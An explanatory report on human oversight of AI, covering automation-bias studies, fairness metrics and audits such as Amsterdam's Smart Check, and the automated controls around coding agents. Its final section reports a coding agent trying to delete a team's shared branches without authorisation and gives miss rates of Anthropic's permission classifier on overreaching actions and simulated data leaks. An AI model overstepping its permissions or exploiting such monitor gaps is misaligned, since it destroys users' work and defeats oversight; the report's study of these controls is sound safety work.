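In the coding experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues still found a difference after allowing for how hard each task was, but these 35 results came from only 18 people. Across all task orders, participants caught about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure. If the pattern is real, a failure makes people more careful for a few minutes, and a single success relaxes them again.

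Even a fully alert person tends to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In simulated baggage searches, for example, people miss a larger share of weapons when few bags contain one. One reason is that people change how suspicious something must look before they act on it. Suppose an overseer wants to be right as often as possible, and treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If *p* is the base rate of harmful actions, the overseer should stop an action on seeing some clue only if

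(chance of the clue in a harmful action) ÷ (chance of the clue in a harmless action) > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

If half of all actions are harmful, the right-hand side is 1, so any clue that is more common in harmful actions than in harmless ones justifies stopping. If 1 action in 100 is harmful, the right-hand side is 99, so a clue that is 20 times as common in harmful actions is not enough. The overseer can tell harmful actions from harmless ones equally well in both cases, but a larger share of harmful actions falls below the threshold in the second.

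This policy is sensible only if the two mistakes are equally bad. If missing a harmful action does 99 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one, the threshold at a base rate of 1% drops back to 1. An overseer who has seen thousands of harmless actions and no disasters may find it hard to keep acting on such weak clues.

Changing the mix of cases could therefore change how people judge them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises this possibility for AI that sorts mammograms by risk. The sorting would give radiologists a higher share of cancers than usual, which might shift their threshold without their noticing.

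Because of this effect, overseers at work may miss a larger share of errors than the participants in the experiments did. Two thirds of the agent's solutions in the coding study were faulty, and 30% of the main set of suggestions in the mammography study were wrong, while overseers at work see far fewer errors. But they also have more at stake than laboratory volunteers, which should make them more careful.

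### Losing the skill to step in

Bainbridge's paper is also the classic source for the worry that people lose their skills when machines do the work. One of her "ironies of automation" is that designers leave people to take over when the machine fails, which takes skill, but automation removes the routine practice that maintains that skill.

Some direct evidence now comes from medicine. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study of four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software for spotting bowel growths. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they continued to do some without the software. In these unassisted examinations, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time in the three months before the software was introduced and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

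The study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use the software, so something else may have changed between them. Zhou points out that it also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can affect how much they find.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, this final rate was no better or worse than the first.

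The Polish doctors still used AI on other patients during the same months, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring about doctors' long-term abilities but less so about oversight, because an overseer normally works while the machine is still in use, as the Polish doctors did.

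AI may even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

In the survey behind *Hedwig*, 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents listed losing their understanding of the code among their leading concerns. Even an excellent programmer may not know how a particular program works if an agent wrote most of it. This matters when the agent breaks something and the programmer has to fix it.

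### When does a person improve on the machine?

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* imagines a diagnostic system that is right in 90% of cases, overseen by doctors who are right in 80%. The doctors can improve on the system only if they can tell which of its answers are wrong. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and *s* the share of its correct answers that the overseer spoils. The pair beats the machine alone if

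(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *s*

The more accurate the system, the fewer of its correct answers the doctors can wrongly change before they lower overall accuracy. If the system is right in 90% of cases and the doctors correct half of its errors, they add 5 percentage points, so they must spoil fewer than about 1 in 18 of its correct answers to improve the overall result. If it is right in 99% of cases, correcting half of its errors adds only half a point, and they must spoil fewer than about 1 in 200.

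Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of many such experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. According to In-Mind's summary of this and related work, human involvement tends to make AI-based decisions less accurate, and a person and an AI together rarely beat the AI alone. Where the AI is better than the person, working together may still be slightly better than the person deciding alone.

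In a trial that Sánchez reviews, fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to the language model GPT-4. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked the wrong questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. In the second case, they would have trusted the machine too little, the opposite of automation bias.

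The knee-scan experiment is an exception. Its counts imply that the AI alone was right in about 91% of cases, the clinicians alone in 87%, and the two together in 96%. When clinicians saw the AI's opinion, they still gave the right answer in about two thirds of the cases it got wrong, and they gave a wrong answer in fewer than 1 in 100 of the cases it got right. It probably helped that the two were similarly accurate and made different mistakes. Clinicians working without the AI were right on about three quarters of the scans it got wrong. The AI also displayed its confidence in each diagnosis, which gave the clinicians some idea of when to doubt it.

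Later work has added to the meta-analysis without overturning it. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or the standard reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported programme detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common in the AI group. This is strong evidence that people with AI can outperform people without it on real patients and at a realistic base rate. But no group had AI alone, so the trial doesn't show how much the radiologists contributed.

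Oversight can also be worthwhile when it doesn't improve on the machine's average accuracy. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between an overseer who takes over when the system fails, one who detects its errors, and "synergy", in which the person and machine together do better than either alone. Synergy is the hardest to achieve, and a law meant to prevent harm need not require it, because preventing one disaster may justify a few needless stops.

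### How developers check their agents

In experiments, people get a fixed task and an error to find, while developers at work choose what to check. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents in their jobs. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

Developers did most of their oversight before or after the agent ran. Beforehand, they listed things the agent must never delete, agreed a plan with it and divided large jobs into small ones. Afterwards, they reviewed the finished code. They rarely watched the agent at work, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because small tasks finished quickly. Many of these agents ran without the monitoring that a human-on-the-loop design depends on.

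Review was hard because the developers had not written the code. One reported spending "quite a bit of time" understanding it just to change something like a font size. If they asked the agent to fix a mistake, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. So they took shortcuts. Some trusted that the agent had done what its plan described, so if the plan looked good, they assumed the code was good. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

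Both shortcuts can miss errors. Reading a plan doesn't show whether the agent followed it. Tests catch only the failures someone thought to test for, and if the same agent wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. In the coding experiment, the silent defects were designed to pass the check, and participants missed most of them. Subtle bugs that pass review were the most common leading concern in the *Hedwig* survey, named by 13 of 21 users.

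The developers were careful with some code. One who worked on software that other teams depended on said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration. Saving attention for the code that matters is reasonable if the developer correctly judges which code that is. Interviews can show what people say they do, but not how many errors they miss.

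### Explanations, warnings and training

Explanations did little to help clinicians catch a biased AI's errors in a University of Michigan study led by Sarah Jabbour. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that predictions from a deliberately biased AI lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. When the same kind of predictions came with explanations, accuracy still fell by about 9 points. Accuracy was more than 4 points above the baseline when an ordinary AI's predictions came with explanations, but this reflects the benefit of good advice, not an ability to catch errors.

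Many explanations of a model's predictions are approximations that software calculates afterward. Sánchez notes that they don't reproduce the model's computation, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A persuasive explanation may increase people's trust in a wrong answer.

Better displays of an agent's work have had mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies on how people check an agent's record of its steps. With a standard, wordy display, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, which is useful, but they also became more confident without becoming more accurate.

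Warnings are easier to provide, and Article 14 relies on something similar when it requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, but the evidence on whether they work is discouraging. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even when told that the system was unreliable. The clinicians in the knee-scan study had seen examples of the AI's mistakes and been told not to rely on it completely, particularly when its confidence was low, but it still misled them 132 times.

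Training may work better than a warning, but no good test of it exists yet. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Half received a language model's suggestions, which contained serious errors in three of six cases, and their reasoning suffered. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

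Feedback on one's own mistakes looks more promising. In the coding experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out before they started the second three. They caught 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, while their confidence hardly changed. Practice could explain some of that gain. At work, people rarely learn about the errors they missed. This is one argument for planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them, a measure that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

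### What an overseer can catch

People are good at catching a machine's errors when the errors are visible. Participants in the coding experiment readily noticed the bugs that made the automatic check fail. Colonoscopy software marks a spot, and the doctor only has to look at the tissue to see whether the mark is right. In one trial of 685 patients, such software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most in tasks like this, where checking its output is quick, and least where checking a diagnosis takes as much reasoning as making one. That fits the evidence, although no trial has tested it directly.

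The overseer also has to be able to do the task themselves. The advanced programmers and the very experienced radiologists were misled least by the machine's errors, presumably because they could check its output against their own judgment.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the coding tasks in which they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to fixing the bug, so the figures don't show that five more minutes would have helped those who missed it. Participants who succeeded also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. An employer who measured oversight by counting clicks could easily underrate the best reviewers.

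People who review cases one at a time can't catch an error that shows only across many cases, however much skill or time they have. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. The hospitals had used it routinely without recognising how badly it performed. A doctor who saw one alert at a time could dismiss a false one but couldn't count the sepsis patients the model had missed.

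Many of a coding agent's errors are harder to spot than the failed check but easier than the sepsis model's errors, because the evidence is available but someone has to look for it. Even the advanced programmers in the experiment missed over 40% of such errors. A programmer has a fair chance of stopping an agent from deleting old branches if the approval prompt lists each branch and who last worked on it.

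## What do automated bias checks measure, and what do they leave out?

Software can compare thousands of decisions at once, so it can reveal unequal treatment that someone reviewing one case at a time would miss. *Bias tooling* measures differences in a model's results between groups of people, or adjusts the model to reduce them. Two of the best-known packages are AI Fairness 360, from IBM, and Fairlearn, which Microsoft started and an open-source community now maintains.

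The developer gives the software the model's decisions and each person's group, such as their sex or nationality. Many metrics also need the correct answer for each person, such as whether an applicant could do the job. The software calculates the same metric for each group and reports the difference or ratio between the results.

If the gap is too large, the developer can change the data, the training or the threshold. Changing the data often means *reweighting*, or making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose investigators found mistakes in 60 of 100 past benefit claims from one group and 40 of 100 from another. If each of the 60 counts as five-sixths of a claim and each of the 40 as one and a quarter, both groups have the equivalent of 50 claims with mistakes. For claims without mistakes, the two groups' weights are swapped, which gives each group the equivalent of 50 of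 those too. A model trained on the weighted claims is less likely to link either group with mistakes.

Developers can try to reduce unequal results by penalising the model for them during training, or by leaving the model unchanged and setting a different pass mark (threshold) for each group. *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) points out that separate pass marks can amount to direct discrimination, because two people with the same score may get different decisions.

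### A hiring program that passes

The simplest metric is the *selection-rate ratio*, which is the share of one group that the system selects divided by the share it selects from the most-selected group. Under the *four-fifths rule*, which comes from US guidelines on employment discrimination, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. Another metric compares the groups' *true positive rates*. In hiring, a group's true positive rate is the share of its qualified applicants whom the system selects. To meet this standard, the rates must be equal across groups.

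Suppose a program selects from two groups of 100 applicants, each with 50 qualified people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Selected | 50 | 40 |
| Selected and qualified | 45 | 20 |
| Selected but unqualified | 5 | 20 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 40% |

The selection-rate ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.80, so the program just passes the four-fifths rule. But a qualified applicant has a 90% chance of selection in group A and only a 40% chance in group B. The ratio looks acceptable because the program selects unqualified people from group B in place of many qualified people from the same group.

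In group B, the program selects 40% of the qualified applicants and 40% of the unqualified ones, so it does no better than a lottery. This could happen if its developers trained it almost entirely on people from group A. The program needs better information about group B. A lower pass mark wouldn't help if its scores for that group don't reflect who is qualified, because a mark low enough to admit 90% of the qualified applicants would also admit about 90% of the unqualified ones.

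An employer could easily miss this. The selection-rate ratio requires only a count of who applied and who was selected. To calculate the true positive rate, the employer must also know how many of the rejected applicants were qualified, but it never saw them work.

### Why the metrics conflict

A better program could make every figure in that example equal, because both groups have the same share of qualified people. No program can do this when the shares differ.

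Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group C are qualified, compared with 30 of 100 in group D. A program selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups, so its error rates are equal. It selects 52 people from C (48 qualified and 4 unqualified) and 31 from D (24 and 7). The selection-rate ratio is 0.60, which fails the four-fifths rule. The share of selected applicants who are qualified also differs, at 92% for C and 77% for D.

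If *p* is the share of applicants who are qualified, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the share of unqualified applicants whom the program selects, then

selection rate = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

share of those selected who are qualified = *p* × *t* ÷ (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the selection rates can be equal only if *t* equals *f*, which means the program is as likely to select an unqualified person as a qualified one. The second figure can be equal only if the program never selects an unqualified person. Even a perfect program would select 60 people from C and 30 from D, for a selection-rate ratio of 0.50.

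Someone therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most. An employer who thinks the difference in qualifications is real may prefer equal true positive rates. An employer who suspects that the "qualified" labels only reflect the opinions of earlier, prejudiced managers has a reason to compare selection rates instead, because true positive rates depend on those labels being accurate.

### How developers use the tools

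In spring 2022, Balayn and colleagues interviewed 30 people who build or evaluate machine-learning models. Twenty had used Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360, and the other ten had no practical experience of measuring fairness. Each worked through a plan for a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The ten beginners then took a tutorial on one of the packages and tried a second task, predicting how much people would use medical services.

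The tutorial helped the beginners think about fairness, and one said it made them realise that "there's bias everywhere". Fairness had not naturally occurred to them during the first task, but in the second they discussed how their model might treat groups unequally and weighed one metric against another.

However, 12 of the 30 took the packages at face value, including 6 of the 10 beginners and 2 of the 11 most experienced participants. They calculated every available metric without considering what it meant, or called a model satisfactory once some figures, often chosen arbitrarily, looked good. One participant said that fairness at many companies is "just a small checkbox". Participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or with colleagues from other fields chose metrics to suit the case.

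The participants were volunteers, and Balayn and colleagues recruited some of them through the packages' own discussion channels, so they probably cared more about fairness than most developers do. But they might have taken more care at work, since no real patient depended on their choices in the study. The interviews also can't fully separate the effect of the software from the effect of two hours of questions about fairness, and one beginner gave more credit to the discussion than to the software.

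Cannavale, Voria and colleagues, in *Fairness Set and Forgotten*, examined code instead of asking developers. They found 1,096 projects on GitHub that appeared to use tools for measuring or correcting bias. Nearly half were teaching materials or copies of published experiments, and only 20 distinct projects applied a model to a practical problem. The latest versions of those 20 contained 106 calls to the tools, 99 to measure or display bias and 7 to correct it. Developers usually added the measurements early and then hardly changed them. Code to correct bias appeared in only four projects and tended not to last.

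Cannavale and colleagues warn that relying on an early check creates a false sense of security, because a model that was fair at first can become unfair as the population or the data changes. The danger is real, but their evidence for it is indirect. A check that nobody edits may still run every time the model changes, and readers of the code can't tell whether anyone looked at the results. Half of the 20 projects also began and ended between September and December 2024, leaving little time for maintenance. Measuring bias without using the package's own correction methods isn't necessarily careless either, since a developer who finds a large gap can collect better data or abandon the model.

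### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam used bias tooling much more thoroughly. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation, a job caseworkers had been doing. Investigators could then demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find mistakes in a larger share of investigations, and avoid bias.

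*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a methodology by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, gives the fullest figures on Smart Check. The model scored each welfare application on 15 characteristics and flagged any that scored above 0.56. The characteristics included the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

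Lighthouse compared the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four metrics.

| Metric | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged (false alarm rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

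Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three metrics, but Dutch applicants did worse on the fourth. The figures imply that about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants were worth investigating, so the metrics could not all be equal for both groups. Those percentages depend on the judgement of investigators, who may have been biased themselves.

The city chose to equalise, across groups, the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people, and that no group should bear more of that harm than another. It argued that the fourth metric was mainly about the model's efficiency.

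Next, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, according to the Pulitzer Center. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

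To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality. On the test data, this removed most of the gap in wrongful flags. But the gap between parents and other applicants grew, and so did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. Lighthouse overstates the problem when it compares this to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one metric always increases it on another. Equality on every metric is mathematically impossible when base rates differ, but a poor model can still improve on several at once.

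Some critics doubted that better figures would settle the matter. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory group that included welfare recipients, persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables. In March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide bias against migrant women, or migrant women in particular postcodes.

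The city went ahead and used Smart Check to screen nearly 1,600 real applications between June and August 2023, according to Lighthouse's dates. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, so the bias had changed direction since the first tests. It also increased the number of investigations, and it was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one.

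The extra investigations probably happened because the model had learned from data in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating, which made its threshold too low for ordinary applicants. A higher threshold would have fixed that. Lighthouse found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Some of it may be due to chance, since dividing 1,600 applications by gender or nationality and then counting only the wrongful flags leaves fairly small numbers. A comparison with caseworkers on the same applications would have helped, but accounts conflict on whether one was possible. Lighthouse writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, but according to the Pulitzer Center's article, a person also reviewed each application.

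The project team wanted more time, perhaps a year, to improve the model. But Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm that the pilot had shown to be heavily biased. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

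Amsterdam last changed *Researchworthiness*, its entry on Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, in September 2025. The entry lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim from testing that the model treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. Readers of that page alone would not learn that the pilot found otherwise.

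### When people make the final choice

Smart Check's first tests measured a model's output, but in most organisations a person makes the final decision. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether people remove a model's bias or add their own.

The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums and play a game in which they could return borrowed money. They used the results to train models that predicted who would be a good employee or borrower. Then 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned more if the people they chose had done well. One group decided alone. The others had advice from either a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI, which used both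 and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told those who received advice which kind of AI it came from.

Participants followed the two AIs equally often. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias.

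The AI's advice still influenced participants. Those who decided alone favoured women. With the fair AI, participants showed no such preference, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Before making any choices, German participants tended to say they preferred German applicants, and Italian participants tended to say they preferred Italian ones. These preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

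A bias check on the fair AI would have confirmed that it ignored nationality, but the people using it considered nationality anyway. To discover this, the organisation would have had to measure the final decisions. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, therefore recommends continuously monitoring outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own possible biases.

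The experiment also shows a limit of the tools. Gaudeul and colleagues first tried AI Fairness 360 but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time, so they removed both from the model. In the banking version, measured accuracy fell from about 92% to 85%.

People did better at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 candidate searches over 27 months. For each vacancy, an AI recommended 100 people from the portal's CV database. Recruiters could check the list before doing their own search, or skip it. Kaya, who works at Jobindex, and Bogers compared the share of available women whom recruiters contacted with the share of available men.

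If Jobindex had simply contacted the AI's top recommendations, the selection-rate ratio of women to men would have been 0.70. Recruiters who skipped the list had a ratio of 0.81, and those who checked it had 0.85. Under the four-fifths rule, which Kaya and Bogers use only as an illustration, the AI would have failed on its own but passed with a recruiter.

Recruiters chose when to check the list, partly based on the job's difficulty and industry, so the small gap between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from differences between the jobs rather than from the AI. The evidence that recruiters improved on the AI's choices is more convincing. For vacancies where they checked the list, the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71, compared with 0.85 for the people recruiters contacted.

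Two differences may explain why these recruiters reduced a bias that the Commission's participants did not. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, whereas the experiment showed gender and nationality beside each applicant's grades. Jobindex's recruiters could also run their own searches after using the AI's list. The ratio was 0.79 for candidates they took from the list and 0.88 for those they found themselves. A reviewer who can only accept or reject a recommendation cannot add people the model overlooked.

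The Danish ratios have the same weakness as the 0.80 in the hiring example. They include everyone with a CV in the database, so they don't show whether qualified women had the same chance as qualified men. An average can also hide large differences between occupations. Among electricians, the ratio was only 0.59.

### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen candidates with automated tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's rules require the auditor to compare selection rates, or rates of high scores, by sex and by race or ethnicity. They don't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

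The law could still do some good. Applicants, journalists and lawyers can read a published ratio, and an employer that must publish one has a reason to improve it. But this works only if employers carry out the audits, and the city has done little to ensure this. In December 2025, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of the law's first two years. His office examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called enforcement "ineffective".

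The city had particular trouble spotting violations when an employer neither disclosed that it used AI nor posted an audit, according to a summary of the review that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. Applicants to such an employer have no reason to complain, because they don't know a program screened them.

Even full compliance would not have exposed the program that chose between groups A and B. Its auditor would have published a ratio of 0.80, which would not have alarmed a qualified applicant from group B who looked it up.

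### The case for measuring

The strongest argument for bias tooling is that organisations without it may discover discrimination only after it has harmed thousands of people. The Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk profiles. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam was able to stop its live pilot after one summer and fewer than 1,600 applications because it had measured the pilot's results instead of relying on the earlier tests.

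Measurement also showed that the caseworkers were biased, and Amsterdam went back to relying on them when it abandoned the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that this was also a decision in favour of a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human agents, and noted that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. By June 2025, the city had several times postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' bias.

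This is a good reason to measure people's decisions as well as a model's. It is a weaker reason to prefer the model, since Smart Check was also biased and was no better at finding mistakes. Smart Check's good test results helped to justify the pilot. When other results were bad, the pilot ended only because an official with the power to stop it took them seriously.

### What no metric decides

A metric can compare how a welfare model treats two groups, but it can't determine whether the city should screen applicants for fraud this way. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The Participation Council objected that there was too little fraud to justify an algorithm. Both points would still apply if the model wrongly flagged the same share of every group.

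Someone also has to decide who may halt the system, preferably before the results arrive. In Amsterdam, Groot Wassink could halt it, but the elected council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it. Developers may have even less say. Participants in Balayn and colleagues' study often said they could report a model's harms, but that whoever had requested the model would decide whether to use it.

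Individuals also cannot learn from group figures whether the system treated them correctly, or how to contest the result. Under Amsterdam's plan for Smart Check, one employee would confirm that a flagged application was worth investigating, another would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision. The first could prevent an investigation of a wrongly flagged applicant. By the time the third made a decision, investigators might already have examined the applicant's bank records and visited their home, which a favourable decision could not undo.

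## Do automated safety controls work better than human approval?

The controls around a running agent deal with one action at a time, whereas bias checks compare many past decisions. Some of these controls replace the person who would otherwise approve the action. The controls fall into five main kinds, and each would have handled Claude Code's attempt to delete the shared branches differently.

A *fixed permission rule* matches the name of a tool or the text of a command and always produces the same result. In Claude Code, users can write rules that allow an action, deny it or require approval. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a deny rule applies even in the mode that skips nearly all other checks. A rule requiring approval for deletions on the server would have shown the programmer the command before it ran. But the rule can't distinguish an abandoned branch from one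 that a colleague still needs, so the programmer would have to review every deletion. Many people respond by loosening their rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and Anthropic found that many of these rules covered almost any command.

Rules can also refer to consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, but then software has to identify which tools have those consequences. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model do this from the tools' descriptions. In a simulation, a ban on one type of action failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed.

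An *isolated environment*, or sandbox, limits what an agent can reach, whatever command it runs. If the sandbox had held no password for the team's server, the agent could not have deleted anything there, and nobody would have had to judge what the programmer meant. But a sandbox does not protect what is inside it, so the agent could still delete the programmer's only copy of an unfinished file. A sandbox also blocks legitimate work that needs the network until someone configures an exception. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. In a later article on containment, Anthropic wrote that it had put most of its engineering effort into such limits, and that any probabilistic defence will miss something.

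A *content filter* examines text. Claude Code's filter scans web pages, files and other material before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if it detects *prompt injection*, meaning instructions that an outsider has planted to take over the agent. This filter would not have saved the branches, because no outsider was involved. Other content filters look for misuse by the user, such as requests for help with a cyberattack.

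A *permission classifier* is a model that decides, in place of a person, whether an agent's proposed action may run. It is meant to assess how dangerous the action is and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic designed its classifier to block the branch deletion as unauthorised.

An *automatic stop* halts the agent when it crosses a preset limit. Claude Code pauses after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it ends the run. Because the stop only counts blocked actions, it is useful against an agent that keeps trying forbidden actions but not against a single mistaken deletion.

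### How a permission classifier decides

Anthropic calls the mode that uses its classifier "auto mode" and published the first test results in March 2026. Most actions never reach the classifier, because Claude Code lets the agent read and search files freely and edit files inside the project, where version control usually lets the user undo a mistake. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

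It works in two stages. First, a model instructed to block if in doubt gives a quick verdict. If the verdict is to block, the model reviews the same information and reasons step by step before deciding. An agent whose action is blocked receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm tends to result in one retry.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data somewhere it shouldn't go.

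| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate, real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate, real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Miss rate, artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can release actions that the first stage flagged but can't block those it let through, so any reduction in false alarms risks more misses. In these tests, it released about 95% of the flagged actions that were harmless and about 11% of those that were overreaching.

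That trade-off is reasonable when harmful actions are rare. Suppose 10 actions in 10,000 are harmful. The first stage alone would stop about 9 of them and 849 harmless ones, so about one block in 90 would be justified. With both stages, the classifier would stop about 8 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones, so about one block in six would be justified.

The 17% miss rate is based on only nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

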